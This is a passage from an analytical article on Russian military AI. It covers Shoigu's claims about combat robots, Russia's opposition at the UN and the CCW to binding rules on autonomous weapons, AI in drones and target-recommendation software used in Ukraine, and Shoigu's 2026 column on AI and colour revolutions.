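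In March 2018 Bendett offered an explanation for this gap. Shoigu had just spoken about remote-controlled vehicles, and Bendett inferred that they were the priority. He argued that autonomy on the battlefield was "proving elusive" for ground robots, so the government was increasingly favouring systems with a human in the loop. Shoigu's answer is rather weak evidence for this, because the questioner had brought up remote control. Anisimov's findings a few weeks later support Bendett much better. The Marker's firing tests came later, but they did not change how soldiers controlled the robots already in service.

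### Russia's position at the United Nations

Russia opposes new international rules on autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2021, the year of Shoigu's lecture, the Russian Federation (2021) told the convention's expert group that it opposed both a binding treaty and a moratorium on developing or using such weapons.

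Its position has barely changed since. In a working paper of June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) gave several reasons:

- Existing humanitarian law already applies to weapons that use AI, and states must already review the legality of any new weapon.
- Countries have not agreed on basic terms, including "AI" itself, so talks on bans would be premature.
- AI can make attacks more accurate, reduce human error and keep soldiers out of danger.
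- Western standards for "responsible" military AI would protect the lead of the countries that wrote them.

Russia accepts human control in principle. In a 2024 submission, the Russian Federation called it "an important constrainer" and said responsibility lies with the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use. But it wants each state to decide what form control takes, and it rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which many other countries use, as political and without legal basis. It says states can ensure control "by means other than direct control", such as reliable engineering, supervision of the factory, and limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack.

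This standard is so loose that a machine that chose its own targets and fired at them could meet it, provided an official had set the limits beforehand. The submission also says that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, so the power to stop an attack might rest with a machine. Russia does recommend continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission, but only as one measure that "could be effective".

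Russia has voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. The United Nations reported that the December 2024 vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and that only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting no. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) shows that Russia had also voted no in 2023. Its delegate objected that the resolution would start rival talks in New York and that it focused on the weapons' dangers while neglecting their advantages.

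The Assembly adopted the next resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Given its earlier votes, Russia was very probably among the six, although the UN library's catalogue lists it, presumably by mistake, as an additional sponsor. Russia certainly opposed a broader resolution on military AI in committee in November 2025, as did the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

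The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol. Most members supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was enough, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia disrupted the opening day by starting a dispute over observers' rights.

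The talks ran past their deadline into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how supporters of a treaty weakened the text step by step to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral source, but Reuters also reported that Russia repeatedly raised objections on the last scheduled day (*Thorny UN talks on regulating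 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Critics dispute Russia's main argument. The Red Cross says that humanitarian law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, and campaigners add that such weapons can behave unpredictably and kill the wrong people. Russia's complaint that the terms are still unsettled also becomes less convincing with time, because the talks have lasted more than a decade and Russia has helped to prolong them. Russia has a better case that "meaningful human control" is vague, but negotiations would be the obvious place to make the phrase more precise.

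Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, raises another objection in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Russia says that advanced weapons can help armies obey the law, yet its forces in Ukraine have deliberately attacked civilians with drones. This is strong evidence against trusting Russia to police itself. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, because human operators chose the targets and controlled the drones throughout.

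### Shoigu's wording and the official line

Shoigu's claim does not break any rule that Russia has accepted. Russian diplomats have never promised that a person will approve every shot. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes one who told a UN debate in May 2023 that while many delegations put human control first, Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Russia's position would allow a robot to fight by itself within limits set by a commander. In a 2025 submission, Russia cited the 2022 concept for AI weapons as part of its respect for humanitarian law, but outsiders cannot check whether the concept is any stricter without the text.

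Shoigu's claim is harder to reconcile with Russia's account of which weapons exist. In its 2024 submission, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous uncrewed system that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". Taken literally, Shoigu's statement three years earlier announced serial production of such a weapon. Yet in the submission Russia calls existing weapons "highly automated military systems" and asks other countries not to treat them as a special category. The Uran-9 would at most belong to that group, since a soldier has to aim and fire it. Shoigu was most likely describing vehicles that go into battle without a crew, though a general audience would naturally take his words to mean that they could fight on their own.

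## Drones, the war in Ukraine and Shoigu's remarks as Security Council secretary

In Ukraine the Russian army came to rely on cheap drones and small ground robots. By April 2024 Shoigu was asking industry for low-cost ground robots that it could deliver quickly. A month later he became secretary of the Security Council. Under his successor, Andrei Belousov, the Defense Ministry has reported using AI in drones and testing it in software that recommends targets. Shoigu has since written that the West could use AI to bring down governments.

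### Cheap robots for the front

In April 2024 Shoigu went to the Patriot exhibition centre outside Moscow to check on robots and other weapons whose development he had ordered. Eighteen companies showed him more than 30 new designs, according to www1.ru's *Шойгу представили более 30 перспективных образцов вооружения в центре «Патриот»* ("Shoigu shown more than 30 promising weapons at the Patriot centre"). The designs included wheeled and tracked platforms and a transport robot that could deliver supplies, evacuate the wounded or carry weapons.

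Shoigu praised a medical robot, saying that troops in combat badly needed it, and told the engineers to refine it and put it into serial production. He wanted such machines to reach the troops "as soon as possible" and be "as cheap as possible". In 2021 he had talked about the range of combat robots' weapons and their ability to fight on their own. His new priorities suited the war better, because an evacuation robot has to drive under fire and will often be lost, so the army needs many of them and can't spend much on each. The 12-tonne Uran-9, which does not seem to have fought in Ukraine, is nearly the opposite of what he was asking for.

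Shoigu continued to pursue armed robots, instructing developers to fit machine guns to a fire-support robot that, according to www1.ru, could take part in assaults. Three years after his claim about combat robots, the army was apparently still looking for an armed ground robot it could use in the war.

None of Shoigu's reported remarks at Patriot concerned autonomy or AI. The article ends by mentioning that the armed forces are receiving drones with AI, but that refers to earlier news on the same site. The display also included a wearable device that lets soldiers quickly send target coordinates to artillery crews. This was closer to his January 2023 request for AI to improve command and communications.

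### AI in Russian drones

Soldiers steer most of the small attack drones in this war by remote control. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and flies the drone into the target. Long-range drones such as the Geran-2, in their basic form, fly without a pilot to coordinates entered beforehand and do not search for targets.

Operators can lose the link to remotely controlled weapons, as happened with the Uran-9 in Syria. In Ukraine the usual cause is jamming. Both armies have responded with drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable and with software that can take over some of the pilot's work.

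Belousov described the Russian software at a meeting with military correspondents in June 2026. He called the introduction of AI one of the ministry's priority projects, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. He said drones now use AI mainly to recognise images and lock on to targets automatically, and to navigate.

With automatic lock-on, software tracks the target and steers towards it, so the drone can finish its attack even if the signal drops out. Image recognition identifies objects such as vehicles in the camera picture, and navigation software can help a drone find its way when jamming blocks satellite signals. How much a person decides depends on how the army combines these functions. If a pilot chooses a vehicle and the software only follows it, the human decision comes seconds before the strike. The last human decision may be the launch, however, if the software both recognises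 the vehicle and locks on without the pilot's confirmation. Belousov's reported remarks are consistent with both arrangements.

He was still more specific than Shoigu had been in 2021. He named the functions, so others could check his claim, for example by examining drones that Ukraine has captured. But he gave no models, numbers or error rates, and as the minister responsible he has an interest in reporting progress. His remarks are reasonable evidence that Russia puts such software in some of its drones, but poor evidence of how many have it or how well it works.

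Belousov added that neural networks "must be trained". He said the ministry was introducing a hardware and software system called DC and filling it with data for all its drone units. He did not say where the data came from, though the war must produce a lot of drone video. The ministry was also working on AI for air defence, and he said it had to complete seven projects by the end of 2026. A few days earlier he had told graduates of military academies that the forces were introducing AI, robotics and integrated control systems, according to the Russian magazine Profile.

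### Svod

Svod, by contrast, is meant to share information among people. In December 2025 Belousov ordered the ministry to introduce it by September 2026 in all six groupings, the large commands into which Russia divides its troops in the war.

Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy minister for digital and technological development, told Kommersant on 24 November 2026 that Svod is a set of digital services that share data, functions and security, rather than a single program. It gives soldiers information about enemy aircraft, electronic warfare, engineering works such as obstacles, and other conditions around them. Information moves up and down the chain of command and between units on the same part of the front, which can send each other the locations of targets.

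Shcherbinin insisted that Svod is not an automated system for commanding troops. Such a system, known in Russian as an ASUV, typically helps a headquarters plan, sends its orders to units and tracks whether they carry them out. Svod, which ordinary soldiers can use as well as commanders, is meant to show what is happening and let users share information. If a unit reports an enemy gun through Svod, neighbouring units can see its position, but somebody still has to decide whether to fire and give the order.

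The ministry began with a trial of Svod in the Centre grouping in 2025. Shcherbinin said that by September 2026 all six groupings were using its services "to one extent or another", and he concluded that the ministry had carried out Belousov's order. His conclusion holds only if the order required no particular level of use, since his wording would be true even if only a few officers in each grouping had access. RIA Novosti reported more cautiously that the groupings had "tested" the system, while the ministry's television channel, Zvezda, wrote that all six had used it.

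Shcherbinin acknowledged that the work was unfinished. The ministry now has to add users and services, extend Svod to more levels of command and train instructors. Each grouping has a support centre, which soldiers can contact by secure telephone, messaging app or chatbot to report faults and suggest new functions. Developers then send an update to everyone. Civilian companies maintain software in a similar way, whereas the weapons projects that ERA was supposed to shorten took ten years. Zvezda noted that Shcherbinin had earlier said the new system had made Russian troops more effective, but it gave no measurements.

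A system that connects so many users also gives an enemy more ways to break in. Shcherbinin said that Ukraine was already using AI against Russian systems, and that this AI included "multi-agent systems", in which several AI programs work together. TASS's *Ukraine uses AI to interfere with Russian military systems* reports his claim, but the remarks it quotes contain no example of such an attack.

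### Software that recommends targets

The ministry is also trying out software that goes a step beyond Svod and proposes what to do with the information. Shcherbinin compared it to products of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies. As Kommersant summarises his account, such a system works in stages:

1. It collects data from sensors, open sources and satellites.
2. It builds a picture of the battlefield and keeps it up to date, with AI identifying objects and the connections between them.
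3. It recommends which objects to destroy or suppress.
4. It compares the available weapons by speed, range, accuracy and cost, and suggests which to use.

Shcherbinin said, "We are introducing such systems," and added that some were undergoing "combat trials". He said that NATO countries used similar technology and that both sides were using it in Ukraine.

RIA Novosti's report on the same interview had a headline about AI "for making decisions" in battle, and said the technology makes it possible to take decisions on the battlefield. In Kommersant's fuller account, the software analyses and recommends, but a reader of RIA Novosti's report could easily conclude that it decides whom to attack. Some outlets had similarly exaggerated Shoigu's lecture in 2021 by adding AI to his claim about combat robots.

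The difference may be smaller in practice than on paper. An officer who receives dozens of recommendations an hour, each with a weapon already suggested, may approve them with little thought. Whether the human decision means much depends on how long officers take, what they can check and how often they refuse. Shcherbinin's published remarks do not address these points or name the systems in trials or the units testing them. The phrase "combat trials" suggests use in real operations, not just at a firing range, and implies that the ministry has not finished evaluating the software.

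This is the kind of AI that Shoigu had asked for in January 2023, an aid to command, and it has little to do with robots that fight on their own. Shcherbinin expects AI to largely decide which side has military superiority. He told Zvezda's viewers, in remarks released by the ministry, that future wars will take place on land, on water, in the air, in space and in the information sphere at once, and that armies will hardly be able to process the data without AI.

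The ministry also uses AI in its offices, where it runs a reference system based on a large language model in its confidential network, Kommersant reported. More than 2,000 people in 35 central bodies of the ministry have access, according to the newspaper's article *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026) ("More than 2,000 people have gained access to the Defence Ministry's language model"). They are a small share of the ministry's staff, and the number with access does not measure how often they use the system.

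### Shoigu on AI and "colour revolutions"

On 18 June 2026, Shoigu wrote about AI in a column on political interference, "The Principle of Destroying the Undesirable", in the pro-government newspaper Izvestia (2026). The column deals with "colour revolutions", a name for the mass protests that brought down governments in countries such as Georgia and Ukraine. Shoigu defines them as "externally coordinated actions" to overthrow governments without the direct use of armed forces.

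He divides them into three stages. Foreign sponsors first spend up to five years building a protest movement and winning over part of the elite. Protesters then try to force the government out through mass demonstrations, and finally the opposition takes over the state and seeks international recognition.

Shoigu devotes one paragraph to AI. He writes that those who want to change a government "see significant potential" in it and intend to use it to process large amounts of data about a country, find the weak points of its ruling elite and draw up detailed plans for intervention. He says AI could also uncover people's personal and business connections, political preferences and psychological traits, so that organisers could target information campaigns at particular groups.

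Shoigu's claim was about intentions, and RIA Novosti accurately wrote that the West "intends" to use AI in this way. The state broadcaster's site Vesti, however, announced that the West had "begun actively using" it. The news site FederalPress linked the AI plans to Africa, although Shoigu's passage on Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and the Republic of the Congo is about digital tools in general.

Shoigu offers no evidence for the intention. He names no programme, document or official, and no protest in which anyone used AI. He says organisers tested "modern IT technologies" during protests in Slovakia, Turkey, Nepal and Serbia in 2025, but the tools he lists are social media, messaging apps, unregistered mobile phones and the Starlink satellite service. Protesters can choose these tools themselves, so using them is not evidence of a foreign organiser.

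The technical part of his claim is more plausible. Software can map people's connections and sort them by their views, and a government or a private company could use the results to target propaganda. The target-recommendation software that Shcherbinin described five months later does something similar for a military purpose, drawing on open sources and looking for links between objects. This shows that such methods exist, but not that Western governments plan to use them to overthrow anyone.

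The protests Shoigu cites could also have a simpler explanation, which is that people may have protested over their grievances without any foreign plan, AI-assisted or not. He mentions corruption scandals in Nepal, a worsening economic crisis in Peru and a man in Tunisia who set himself on fire over corruption and official inaction. Shoigu treats such events as triggers that organisers exploit, and he concedes that governments' mistakes help them.

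He ends by calling for "systematic monitoring" of such threats and a regular exchange of experience between Russia and friendly countries. He does not propose that Russia use AI for this, but the idea came up at the Security Council a month later.

### The Security Council in July and November 2026

On 10 July Putin and members of the council discussed information-security threats from new technologies, according to RIA Novosti. A week later the business newspaper Vedomosti reported that the council had discussed using AI to forecast risks and threats to national security. The headline attributes the proposal to the council, not to Shoigu. As secretary, Shoigu prepares the council's work, so he probably had some part in putting the subject on its agenda, but that is not enough to treat the proposal as his own view.

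That September, Dmitry Medvedev, the council's deputy chairman, said that fears of AI escaping human control were not groundless and that countries would do well to agree on common principles for regulating it, according to the Moscow news site m24.ru. In his June column, Shoigu had treated AI only as a tool, dangerous because of the people who might use it. The two views are compatible, but Medvedev's concern is a reason to negotiate with other countries, including Western ones, while Shoigu's is a reason to guard against them.

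Shoigu spoke about foreign technology again on 9 November 2026, at the annual meeting of security council secretaries from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. He warned that countries could lose their sovereignty in critical areas of government and the economy because of Western technical and digital systems. "Put simply, infrastructure can be switched off in an instant," he said, according to RIA Novosti. He was speaking about digital systems in general, and the agency's report does not mention AI.

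The warning has some basis, since a supplier can end a service or withhold updates, and Western companies had left Russia after the invasion of 2022. But any foreign supplier, including a Russian one, poses the same risk, and Shoigu warned only about Western ones. He asked the other governments to take a "wise" state approach that would keep such projects from harming their sovereignty and security.
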